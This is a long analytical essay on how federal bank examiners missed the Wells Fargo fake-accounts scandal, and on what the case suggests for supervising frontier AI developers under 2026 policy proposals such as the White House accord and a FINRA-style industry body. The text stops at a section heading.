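# Lessons from the Wells Fargo supervisory failure for overseeing AI developers

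## How bank examiners missed the fake accounts at Wells Fargo

From 2002 to 2016, thousands of employees at Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, opened accounts and ordered cards that customers had not asked for, chiefly to meet sales targets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, had a team of examiners assigned to the bank. The examiners knew of complaints about the practice by December 2009 but did not examine how the bank controlled its selling until February 2015. The case matters to anyone who plans to inspect or audit AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because problems at these companies may also first appear as many small, scattered failures that each look harmless.

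### What the staff did

In February 2020 Wells Fargo settled criminal and civil investigations. The Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* lists the practices the bank admitted to, which people inside the bank called "gaming". Staff forged signatures, used existing customers' identities to open checking and savings accounts, applied for credit cards, and created PINs to activate debit cards that nobody had requested. They also changed customers' contact details, partly to keep customers from finding out and partly to keep the bank's own satisfaction surveys from reaching them. In a practice known internally as "simulated funding", an employee moved money from a customer's real account into the new one, so that the customer appeared to have paid into it. The transfer could leave the real account short and the customer with an overdraft fee.

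The sales targets came from a strategy of cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. Executives wanted eight products per household. According to the OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017), the bank made this its second strategic initiative in 2006, under the slogan "Going for Gr-Eight", and the plan amounted to doubling the number of products per household. By 2010 the average was 6.06. The pressure fell on the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches and brought in more than half of the company's revenue. Its pay plan rewarded sales volume. The bank has admitted that the division's top managers knew of the gaming by 2002 and knew that the sales goals were making it worse.

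Nobody has an exact count of the fake accounts. In September 2016 the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million* gave the first official estimate, based on the bank's own analysis: roughly 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card accounts that customers may not have authorised. A year later Wells Fargo (2017) raised the estimate from 2.1 million to 3.5 million. The new analysis covered more than 165 million accounts from January 2009 to September 2016, up from 93.5 million accounts from May 2011 to mid-2015. It also used a refined method, which by itself added about 450,000 accounts for the original period.

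Both figures could be too high or too low. The analysts looked for patterns of use, such as an account that nobody touched. Some customers willingly open an account and then ignore it, so the total probably includes genuine accounts. But neither analysis covered 2002 to 2008, which the bank's later admissions cover.

Only about 190,000 of the 3.5 million accounts had incurred fees, and the refunds came to some $6.1 million, or around $32 per account. Customers suffered in other ways, including damaged credit scores, and a class-action settlement set aside $142 million. But these sums could not threaten the solvency of a bank with $1.9 trillion in assets, so an overseer who looks mainly for threats to solvency will not find them alarming.

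### Who supervised what

Several federal agencies oversaw Wells Fargo. *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Financial Services Committee that the committee never formally adopted, describes their roles. The OCC supervises the bank, the chartered company that holds deposits and makes loans. The Federal Reserve supervises the holding company, Wells Fargo & Company, which owns the bank, sets its strategy and can dismiss its managers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, enforces federal consumer law. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Securities and Exchange Commission had narrower roles.

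These mandates overlapped. Thomas Curry, then head of the OCC as Comptroller of the Currency, told the Senate in September 2016 that the OCC and the CFPB both had responsibilities for retail sales practices at banks with more than $10 billion in assets (*Testimony of Thomas J. Curry*, 2016). Under a 2012 agreement, he said, the OCC regularly sent the CFPB copies of its examination reports. He also said the OCC's mission included the fair treatment of customers as well as the safety and soundness of banks. So although the CFPB had taken over much of consumer protection from 2011, the OCC still shared responsibility for dealing with fake accounts. The post-mortems concentrate on the OCC because it had the examiners closest to the branches.

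### How the examination team worked

The OCC assigns each of the largest banks a dedicated team, led by an examiner-in-charge, that monitors the bank year-round. The OCC handbook in use at the time called for rotating these staff periodically to keep their view of the bank objective.

The team planned each year's work in a written strategy that listed the examinations it intended to carry out. Examiners described this planning in interviews for *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities* (2020), an audit by the Treasury Department's Office of Inspector General. The team finished its strategy 6 to 18 months before the examinations. The manager of each part of the team identified the greatest risks in that area, and experts at headquarters added requirements or suggestions. Any later change needed a justification and approval from senior officials.

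Each examination covers one subject, such as fraud controls or pay. Examiners can read the bank's policies and interview its managers, or they can go deeper with transaction testing, which means pulling actual cases and checking what happened in them. Between examinations, they keep assessing the bank's risks. They also score the bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on six components, including capital, management and earnings, and send it a report of examination every year.

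Examiners send the bank the results of a single examination in a supervisory letter. If they found a deficiency that the bank must correct, the letter includes a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), which is confidential and among the mildest steps a bank regulator can take. Curry told the Senate that this kind of supervision settles most problems without formal enforcement. If an MRA does not work, the agency can issue a formal order and impose a fine, both of which are public. Its harsher powers include removing directors, restricting the bank's activities or growth, and appointing a receiver to wind the bank down, though regulators have rarely used these over harm to consumers.

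One matter requiring attention (MRA) at Wells Fargo shows how slowly this milder form of supervision can work. In March 2010 the OCC told the bank to build a single bank-wide system for handling complaints by April 2011. Examiners extended the deadline three times, finally to January 2014, then closed the MRA in October 2013 and moved the unfinished part into a broader MRA on compliance risk. The demand appeared again in the public order of September 2016. The Treasury OIG auditors later recorded that the bank had met the most significant requirements as the OCC first wrote them, but the OCC's own reviewers wrote that examiners had closed the MRA before the bank fully corrected the problem. They added that the original letter had not gone to the board, had not identified a root cause and had not named anyone as responsible.

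### From the first complaints to the penalties

The main dates, most of them from the Treasury OIG timeline, are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2009 | An OCC examiner reads a bank report showing hundreds of internal complaints about sales misconduct |
| January 2010 | Examiners ask senior managers, including the head of the Community Bank, about the complaints |
| October and December 2013 | The Los Angeles Times reports on fake accounts and sales pressure |
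| January 2014 | Examiners discuss the December article with bank executives, and later put sales practices into the plan for fiscal year 2015 |
| February 2015 | The OCC examines the Community Bank's oversight of sales practices for the first time; one MRA follows in April |
| 4 May 2015 | The City of Los Angeles sues the bank; the OCC starts an examination of sales practices across the enterprise |
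| 26 June 2015 | The OCC issues five MRAs |
| 8 September 2016 | The bank agrees to $185 million in penalties: $100 million to the CFPB, $50 million to the city and county of Los Angeles, $35 million to the OCC |

OCC examiners reviewed Wells Fargo's fraud controls in 2010, its complaint system in 2011, the Community Bank's compliance with the law on unfair and deceptive practices in 2013, and pay governance in 2014. Several of these examinations covered areas close to the misconduct, but the OCC's reviewers concluded that the examiners had paid too much attention to the bank's processes and too little to "what those processes were actually reporting". Some findings also took a long time to reach the bank. In November 2011, the OCC carried out a horizontal review of unfair and deceptive practices, which examined several firms on the same question to identify outliers, but Wells Fargo did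 not receive the findings until January 2014.

The five Matters Requiring Attention (MRAs) issued in June 2015 covered the tone set by top management, the lack of a bank-wide programme to oversee selling, the complaint process, weak controls inside the Community Bank, and internal audit's failure to notice these problems or connect them. The examination was a response to the city's lawsuit, and the team issued its letter 53 days after the suit was filed. That speed, after five years, suggests that the faults were not hard to find once somebody looked. But 53 days might not have been enough in 2010, because by 2015 the bank had run its own investigation of simulated funding, the press had described the practice, and the city's lawyers had set out a case.

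The public order came fourteen months after the five MRAs. In the interim, the OCC had the bank hire outside consultants, who delivered findings in October 2015, February 2016 and May 2016. In July 2016 the agency formally concluded that the bank had engaged in unsafe or unsound practices. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve issued an order limiting the holding company's growth.

### The two post-mortems

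Most of what outsiders know about the examiners' side comes from two documents. The earlier one, which Curry announced in the September 2016 testimony, is a 15-page report from April 2017. It was written after Enterprise Governance Supervision, a unit in the OCC's ombudsman's office rather than its large-bank department, reviewed the supervisory record for Wells Fargo. The work took seven months, according to Fortune's *Even the Watchdog Overseeing Wells Fargo Blew It* (2017). The main finding was that the OCC "did not take timely and effective supervisory actions" after it and the bank had identified the problems. A consumer advocate quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. bank regulator was suspicious about Wells Fargo's sales practices* (2017) called the report incredibly frank and did not recall the agency admitting fault in this way over the financial crisis.

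The reviewers also started their account with the January 2010 meeting, earlier than Curry's testimony, which had begun with a small number of complaints that reached the OCC in March 2012.

The reviewers made nine recommendations. In a summary for clients, the law firm Paul Weiss highlighted, among others, regular analysis of complaints and whistleblower cases to find root causes, and checks of other large banks whenever a major problem turns up at one. The OCC reported that it had carried out all nine by June 2018. One of them was to improve supervision of reputation risk, a category under which examiners were supposed to weigh customer complaints but had not done so from 2011 to 2014. In March 2025 the OCC partly weakened the basis for that recommendation by removing references to reputation risk from *Large Bank Supervision* (2018), its handbook for large-bank examiners.

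The second document is the Treasury Inspector General's audit of September 2020. The OCC is a bureau of the Treasury, so the Inspector General is in the same department but outside the agency. The auditors had more evidence: interviews with current and former members of the examination team, their working papers and letters, whistleblower complaints, the 2017 review, and the charges the OCC brought in January 2020 against five former executives, some of whom it accused of misleading examiners. Most of the fieldwork took place between October 2016 and September 2017. The auditors concluded that examiners had missed opportunities from 2010 to 2014, and that the OCC could have grasped the scale of the problem sooner if it had examined sales practices in those years. They made no recommendations because the OCC had already adopted nine recommendations of its own, though the auditors checked the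 paperwork for only two of them.

The published version of the OCC review has blanks in the middle of sentences, including one where the bank's operational risk rating should be. The audit's timeline has blacked-out entries for 2016 and 2017, withheld under the legal exemptions for internal deliberation and for bank examination material. The OCC's reviewers also judged the team by its files, which they complained were poor. For example, the team had once sampled 14 cases from the bank's ethics line, but the reviewers could not find the documentation. So when the reviewers write that they found "no evidence" of a follow-up, the examiners may still have followed up without recording it.

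Hindsight is a problem for both. The interviews took place after the scandal broke, when everyone involved knew which complaints had turned out to matter. The auditors state their central claim as a belief about what the OCC could have done. They did not compare Wells Fargo's complaints with those at other banks, so readers cannot tell how unusual the pattern would have looked in 2010.

The two documents also disagree about 2015. The auditors made a general judgment that the OCC's actions were appropriate from that year on, but the OCC's own reviewers identified specific problems. They called the scope of the February 2015 examination deficient, noting that examiners did not test complaints and rated complaint handling satisfactory while an MRA on the subject was still open. They also faulted the team for sending the April and June letters to executives instead of the board.

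### What the examiners said in their defence

The examiners gave the auditors five kinds of explanation. First, the OCC assigns staff where it sees the most risk, and nobody saw much risk in deposit accounts because banks do not fail over them. Second, the examiners had competing priorities: annual examinations required by law, new standards for large banks in 2014, and two earlier enforcement orders, on money laundering and mortgage foreclosures, that took up so many staff that the examiner-in-charge cancelled other work. Third, they were short of staff, especially in compliance. Fourth, the planning process was rigid, for the reasons described above. Fifth, the bank had a good reputation, so the examiners found its managers' explanation for the rise in complaints reasonable and unrehearsed.

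The staff shortage is the best supported of these explanations. In a November 2013 memo, well before anyone had reason to make excuses, the team wrote that limited staffing and the complexity of the subject had kept it from fully assessing the Community Bank's compliance programme. The two earlier orders are on the public record. The argument that planning was too rigid is weaker. The auditors pointed out that the OCC's handbook allowed changes to the strategy during the year as risks changed, and examiners conceded that they could have reviewed sales practices in 2014.

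The low-risk rating is the least convincing defence. OCC guidance told examiners to do some transaction testing of key controls even in areas they considered low risk, although examiners told the auditors that they knew of no such guidance. The team didn't examine sales practices because it had rated them low risk, so it never produced the evidence that would have led it to raise the rating.

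## Three views of what the case means for AI oversight

People arguing about who should oversee AI developers often cite bank supervision, both as a model and as a warning. Some want examiners like the OCC's, but with better habits. Others prefer independent auditors, or a body that the industry pays for and a government agency controls. Sceptics doubt that examiners find the faults that matter, however many hours they put in. Few of these people have written about Wells Fargo in connection with AI, so applying their arguments to the case takes some inference.

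### How governments oversee AI developers in December 2026

No US federal agency examines AI developers year-round as the OCC examines banks. The main federal instrument is a two-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. It applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four commitments:

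1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the company makes sure that its models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
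4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and sees that the company fixes what they find.

Banks have long had layers like these. Wells Fargo's internal controls, internal auditors and board did not stop the fake accounts. The accord therefore depends heavily on the external check in its third commitment, which it defines only loosely. None of the four commitments requires the auditor's findings to go to a government agency or the public.

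The companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and set dates. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

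A company that misses these dates faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Basu (2026) summarized the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump also opposes federal legislation, and Congress is at an impasse.

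California and New York require developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they evaluate catastrophic risks, along with reports on the capabilities and risks of their main models. The European Union's AI Act is also binding, and developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice as one way to show that they comply. Koonin (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary US federal framework for companies to share models with government evaluators.

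The federal government has also intervened without a settled procedure. After Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable the model, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. So in 2026 American developers have been subject to voluntary promises, state disclosure laws and an occasional drastic order, but very little of the intermediate oversight that makes up most of bank supervisors' work.

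### Standing supervision with better habits

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills defines supervision by two powers that public servants hold. They can obtain a company's non-public information without opening an investigation, and they can use their own judgment about what to do with it. They read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview staff at all levels. If something worries them, they can offer informal advice, require changes, delay a launch or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Wills proposes that legislators forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision.

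The main argument for supervision is that AI changes quickly and many of its gravest risks are still speculative, so legislators who write detailed rules now will probably get them wrong. Supervisors can begin with regular reports, pass good safety practices from one developer to the others, and build expertise as they go. If they then see evidence of danger, they will already have the knowledge and authority to act. They can also find out about unannounced models that a company uses internally, which matters if the most dangerous moments come before release.

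A permanent team for each company has two advantages over periodic inspection. Companies learn to prepare for a fixed set of reports, but they cannot easily prepare for a team that may ask for anything. The team also learns how the company works and whom to ask. Permanent teams are expensive, so they suit industries with few firms and very damaging accidents. In 2014 the Federal Reserve kept 15 to 20 people on each of the eight most important bank holding companies, and fewer than eight American companies are at the frontier of AI. A team can work in the company's offices, as OCC examiners do at the largest banks, or mostly from its own, as British supervisors do.

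Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), two Wharton professors, made a similar case in the Wall Street Journal in May. They wrote that bank supervision "offers the best framework for overseeing the most advanced AI labs". They argued that banks are too complex for legislated rules alone and change too fast for a single initial approval. As quoted in *Experts Everywhere*, a blog post attacking the article, they suggested that industry fees could fund an AI supervisor. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would have some protection from daily political pressure.

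On this view, the Wells Fargo examiners had all the access they needed and did not use it. Once they knew of the complaints, they could have pulled cases from any branch within months. Oversight failed because of the planning cycle, the staffing and the examiners' willingness to believe managers, and an agency can fix all three. In 2017 the OCC's reviewers made nine recommendations aimed at such problems, and an AI supervisor could adopt the relevant ones from its first day.

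This is a fair reading of the record, but it is hard to reconcile with another part of Wills's advice. Wills wants a clearly defined mandate that focuses on the most serious risks, because supervisors otherwise tend to take on more and more. The OCC's examiners followed much the same principle when they rated deposit accounts low-risk. AI supervisors who looked only for catastrophes might rate a run of small failures low-risk too. To avoid this, legislators would have to limit which harms supervisors try to prevent without limiting what evidence they look at.

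The bank failures of 2023 are harder for supporters of supervision to explain. Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank that spring, three of the four largest bank failures in US history by nominal assets. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, describes how people on opposite sides of the usual arguments about bank regulation seemed to agree that supervisors deserved much of the blame. Federal Reserve staff spent more than 20,000 hours supervising Silicon Valley Bank in 2022 but did not escalate their response as the danger grew. The OCC was not in charge there, so the episode does not test the changes it made after Wells Fargo. But it does show a problem that better access would not have fixed, because the examiners had looked at the bank far more closely than those at Wells Fargo and still did too little.

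Wills acknowledges other drawbacks. Supervisors may become too deferential to the companies they oversee, a form of regulatory capture, especially when those companies can offer much higher salaries. They may use their discretion arbitrarily or hold back useful products, and companies may find it hard to know what counts as compliance. The information supervisors hold also makes them a target for hackers. In the longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills grants that supervisors sometimes have real power with little accountability, but argues that they often use it effectively. In Wills's view, how well supervision works depends on the agency's design and whom it hires.

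### Independent auditors and an industry-funded body

Another group would have people outside both the company and the government do the detailed checking. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposes one version of this. Each large developer would test its models, publish regular risk reports, and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of the tests and reports. The government would set standards for evaluators and help ensure that they had funding and access.

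Anthropic would apply these rules only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the usual measure of the computing used in training. The rules would cover only developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The government could block or deter the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, with fines that depend on the company's worldwide revenue and rise for repeated violations. Anthropic has an obvious interest in how governments regulate it, but its proposal goes well beyond the accord it signed three months later, which includes no published reviews or fines.

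Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, puts more emphasis on keeping the government out. Gadinis argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and that they need independent standard-setting and auditing, which a regulator under White House control could not provide.

The most detailed plans copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body of American brokerage firms. FINRA writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and those rules have the force of law. Writing in Lawfare in April 2026, Thomas proposed a similar body for AI. Most of the large developers already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates work on risk, but the forum had no legal powers, compulsory membership or government overseer.

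The idea soon found powerful supporters. Google adopted the structure in a June policy paper. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, recounts that on 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modelled on FINRA. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a plan for such a body, which would report to the SEC.

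In Thomas's design, any organisation with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join the body. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three (FINRA has twelve public governors and ten from industry), and a new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. Technical staff would draft the rules and the government supervisor would approve them. The supervisor could also require the body to produce a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write one itself if the body failed to produce an adequate one.

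Separate enforcement staff would examine developers' work, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Models would have to pass safety evaluations before deployment, even if only the company's own staff would use them. Most disputes would end in a settlement that fixed the problem. The rest would go to formal adjudication, with appeals to the board, then the supervisor, then a federal court.

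Thomas gives two main reasons for preferring this to an ordinary agency. The first is that good AI engineers cost roughly $1 million a year, and Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. A charge on the companies that supply computing power would pay for the new body's staff. This reason has some force, because the shortage of examiners was the best supported of the OCC team's excuses. The second is that the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will after the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter, so a government supervisor's attitude will change with the party in power. The president could not remove the members of a private board.

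*Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), proposes three steps, starting with what a single company can do without waiting for a law. First, the company publishes who can stop a model, who answers for each major decision, and how long it takes to build systems compared with checking them. Next, it signs a contract that gives someone outside the company the power to stop a system. Finally, a law makes the arrangement permanent. The paper notes that bank supervision also began by agreement among the banks, and that statute made it binding later.

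They also consider an outside checker independent only if the company neither pays it nor has authority over it, even when it works in the company's building. They would also ask what checkers can do when they disagree with the company. At most AI developers today, they write, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. An auditor that a company hires under the accord would not count as independent, because the company pays it, and the accord gives it no power to stop anything either.

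People in this camp think oversight of Wells Fargo depended too much on one agency with too many jobs. A specialist whose only task was to test whether the bank controlled its sales practices would have had no other work to put first. The OCC itself turned to outsiders in 2015, when it had the bank hire consultants.

The trouble with this reading is that Wells Fargo already had several overseers, including the CFPB, the Federal Reserve and its own internal auditors, and none of them made the problem public before the newspaper and the city did. Another checker would have helped only by testing what the others took on trust, such as whether customers had asked for their accounts. If its contract had required it to confirm that the bank had a complaints policy, it would probably have checked only that.

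Capture is also a greater danger in a small industry. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd*, an otherwise friendly article, points out that FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, while an AI body might begin with only a handful. Thomas replies that each developer wants its rivals scrutinised, because every rule costs some companies more than others. That may be true, but six companies can also have interests in common. At the signing of the accord, Nvidia's chief executive described the developers as "moving together as one".

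Others doubt that the work should leave government at all. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...*, uses the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with roughly five frontier developers to assess, the government could do the job faster and more independently than a private industry of assessors built from scratch.

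Much of this is still only proposed. Thomas accepts that a full FINRA-style body needs an act of Congress, though the president could sponsor a voluntary forerunner under existing law. The developers instead have the accord, which includes the external auditor from these proposals but not the public authority that would back the auditor.

### Doubts about examiners

The sceptical post *Experts Everywhere* argues that regulators missed an elementary mistake at the banks that collapsed in 2023, which had borrowed for short periods and lent for long ones. It also warns that government staff cannot keep a developer's secrets from Chinese spies or from their own leakers, and says that experts should advise decision-makers but not make the decisions. The post is short and polemical and offers little evidence, but its worry about secrets is serious, and Wills shares it.

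PwC, a consultancy that advises banks, gives a more careful version of this view in *Reimagining the bank examination process* (2025). It describes an examination system that absorbs enormous effort. Planning an examination, carrying it out and drafting any enforcement action can take up to two years, and regulators may take months or years more to close a finding after the bank's final response. Examiners often give trivial and serious faults equal weight and ask for documents even where the underlying control already works. At Silicon Valley Bank, even board papers focused more on complying with standards and answering supervisors than on the risks that led to the bank's failure.

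PwC's other complaint is about fairness. When examiners tell one bank after another to organise its controls in a particular way, they are in effect making rules, but without the public notice and explanation that formal rule-making involves. The industry calls this "regulation through supervision". AI developers could face the same problem. Without an agreed safety standard, an examiner's personal preference may become the standard, and a company that depends on the examiner's goodwill may not want to argue.

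Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision since June 2025, holds a similar view of banking. At her confirmation hearing that April, she said that supervision must be "reformed and refocused" on core and material financial risks, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Senate confirms Bowman as Fed vice chair for supervision* (2025). Her first speech in the post was titled "Taking a Fresh Look at Supervision and Regulation". PwC's *Our Take* (2025) later summarized her approach and told banks to expect more freedom over their governance and risk management, but advised them not to spend less on either. It also quotes her warning that "supervisory box-checking" can distract examiners from probing a bank's financial condition.

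US regulators have since moved a long way in this direction. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), like the OCC, has dropped reputation risk from its supervision (ABA Banking Journal, *Senate confirms Hill as FDIC chairman*, December 2025). In February 2026, FDIC chairman Travis Hill told senators that the agency was concentrating on core financial risks and creating an independent office to hear banks' appeals (Orrick, 2026).

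The FDIC has also raised the asset threshold at which it presumes a bank needs continuous examination. It had previously examined nearly all of its banks with $10 billion or more in assets continuously. The number of open supervisory matters at the Federal Reserve fell in the second half of 2025, according to PwC's *Regulator testimony, prediction markets and resolution reform* (2026).

Regulators have adopted policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate MRAs and similar findings, the main ways they formally criticise a bank. In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap these policies. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports the senator's warning that the policies could hinder oversight just as AI was creating new dangers for banks.

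For a sceptic, Wells Fargo is close to an ideal example of supervisory failure. A resident team knew of the complaints for more than five years before it examined sales practices, and spent much of that time reviewing the bank's procedures. A newspaper and a city attorney's office got further with far less access. Trump made a related point about AI in September, telling reporters that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models".

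The sceptics' diagnosis fits the evidence well, and the OCC's own reviewers largely shared it. The remedy fits much less well, because fake accounts were never a material financial risk to a bank of that size. Examiners who followed Bowman's priorities would have had even less reason to look for them. They would also no longer have had the category of reputation risk, under which they were meant to weigh complaints.

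PwC's alternative would have been hard to apply well to Wells Fargo too. Under it, banks in good condition would write their own plans for finding and fixing problems, and supervisors would monitor progress instead of running traditional examinations. A bank could join only if it handled complaints well and had not materially violated the law. Wells Fargo had an open MRA on complaints from March 2010, which might have kept it out. But the bank would have certified itself before the supervisor made the final decision, and these supervisors thought well of its managers. PwC concedes that misconduct by managers "remains a concern" under any model, although it expects continuous monitoring and whistleblower channels to catch more of it early. Much the same doubt applies to the accord, in which each company designs its own controls and then hires someone to assess them.

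The public record that sceptics rely on also makes supervision look worse than it is. MRAs are confidential, so the public rarely hears about it when an examiner persuades a bank to fix something. But when a bank collapses or a scandal breaks, investigators publish everything they can about what the examiners missed. Nobody outside the agencies can say how much this distorts the picture.

Recent changes in banking count heavily against the hope, among those who favour supervision, that a supervisor will retain what it learns from its failures. The OCC finished its reforms by June 2018, and within seven years new leaders had begun to undo some of them. If legislators want an AI supervisor to keep the lessons of Wells Fargo, they will probably have to write the important ones into statute.

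### Where the views part

Despite their slogans, the three camps overlap. Thomas's private body would employ examiners, Anthropic would give the government power to block a model, and Wills worries about capture as much as any sceptic does. They differ most on five practical questions, and the Wells Fargo record is relevant to each.

1. **Can anyone add up many small failures in time?** Supporters of supervision expect a permanent team to notice a pattern. Sceptics expect the team to produce a long list of minor findings, with the serious one somewhere in the middle.
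2. **Should reports from customers, journalists and staff count as evidence?** A supervisor with wide discretion can follow up a newspaper article. An auditor with a fixed contract may have no way to receive a complaint, let alone investigate it.
3. **How far can a checker rely on what managers say?** Every camp needs the company's cooperation, and each has a different idea of how to test the answers. The accord leaves this to the company and its auditor.
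4. **Should overseers examine what a company rewards?** At Wells Fargo the sales targets drove the misconduct. Pay and promotion at an AI developer may matter in a similar way, and so may the scores by which it trains its models. Sceptics would see the examination of such things as an invitation to meddle.
5. **When should an overseer stop a company from growing?** Wills would allow supervisors to delay a launch or revoke a licence, and Rosenbacke and colleagues would put a power to stop in an outsider's contract. The accord contains nothing of the kind.

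## Can many small failures be added up in time?

Wells Fargo added up its staff's complaints of misconduct, and examiners saw the totals. In December 2009 an OCC examiner read a bank report of 521 complaints that staff had made through the EthicsLine, the bank's internal line for reporting suspected wrongdoing. The complaints were of "sales-integrity violations", the bank's label for misconduct such as opening accounts without consent. The next quarter's report listed 667. When examiners met the head of the Community Bank on 13 January 2010, they asked about 700 cases, according to the OCC review. But nobody had decided how many complaints would be too many, and nobody read the totals alongside the other evidence of the same misconduct in the files.

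### Signals in separate files

The Treasury OIG timeline gives 521 as a running total for the first three quarters of 2009, so 667 is probably the total for the whole year. If so, the last quarter brought 146 new complaints, fewer than the average of 174 in the earlier quarters, and an examiner watching for a sudden jump would not have seen one. The warning sign was the overall rate of complaints. The bank had roughly 200,000 employees, the figure examiners later cited, so it was receiving about one such complaint a year for every 300 employees, and nobody had checked whether that was high for a bank.

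According to the same reports, 180 people had resigned or lost their jobs for gaming sales incentives by the third quarter of 2009, and 242 had by the end of the year. That is more than one departure for every three complaints, which suggests that the bank's own investigators were confirming many of the complaints. Managers told the examiners that the bank's culture encouraged people to speak up, which could explain a lot of complaints but not why so many of them ended with somebody leaving.

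In January 2014 executives told the examiners that the bank had dismissed 30 employees, which the examiners considered immaterial against a workforce of about 200,000. The 30 were branch staff in the Los Angeles region, so the whole workforce was the wrong comparison. The bank's wider investigation ended with 230 departures, which the examiners did not learn about until May 2015. According to the charges the OCC brought against former executives in 2020, even that figure was misleading, because the Community Bank had been dismissing 1,000 to 2,000 people a year for sales-related misconduct.

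The examiners could not have known the last figure in 2014, but their team had been receiving the bank's reports on complaints and dismissals since early 2010. Anyone who had compared the 242 departures in 2009 with the 30 in 2013 would have had an obvious reason to ask the executives about the difference.

Other evidence was scattered more widely:

| Evidence | Who held it | What the examiners did with it |
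|---|---|---|
| Staff reports to the EthicsLine | The bank's audit and security staff, who sent summaries to the OCC team | Asked managers about them but did not establish the cause |
| Customer complaints | The bank's separate business lines; from 2011 the OCC also passed many of those it received to the CFPB | Planned to test some in 2013 but did not |
| Whistleblower cases sent to the OCC | Three separate OCC record systems | Left no documentation for 8 of the 14 sales cases received between March 2012 and September 2016 |
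| A 2013 report on possible simulated funding | The bank's sales-monitoring team | Did not review the resulting investigations until after January 2014 |

The examination team was also divided among specialists in operational risk, enterprise risk and compliance, who each looked at sales practices. The OCC's reviewers later recommended that such teams work together more closely. An outside company labeled the EthicsLine cases as they came in, but examiners found that the labels were often wrong, so the bank's investigators had to redo them.

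### The complaint system that never produced an answer

The OCC used the March 2010 MRA to try to make the bank bring its complaints together, but kept extending the deadline. The bank set up a central process, but it left out whistleblower reports, which were the best evidence anyone had about sales.

The follow-up was slow and mostly about procedure. A senior OCC official approved the cancellation of an examination dedicated to the MRA, so examiners checked on it during a broader one in February 2011. The signs of progress they recorded were mostly two committees, a list of the people involved and a draft policy. In January 2013 the examiner-in-charge approved the last extension because the bank had made substantial progress and was building something more ambitious than the OCC had asked for. That July, the consultancy McKinsey concluded in a report that the bank still needed a central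 process for analysing consumer complaints. When the examiners closed the MRA that October, they set a new target date of January 2016 for the unfinished part.

The Treasury OIG auditors judged this closure more favourably than the OCC's own reviewers did, and noted that standards for analysing complaints had risen since 2010. Both accounts can be true, because the original requirements were mainly for policies and procedures to compile, analyse and report complaints, and a bank can have all of these without anyone finding out why staff are complaining. In April 2017 American Banker noted that the bank had still not corrected the problem, seven years after the OCC first raised it.

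The lesson for an AI overseer is to use the data it already has while it waits for a better system. The OCC team had the EthicsLine totals throughout those years, and examiners could have asked for the case files behind them at any time.

### How the plan delayed a response

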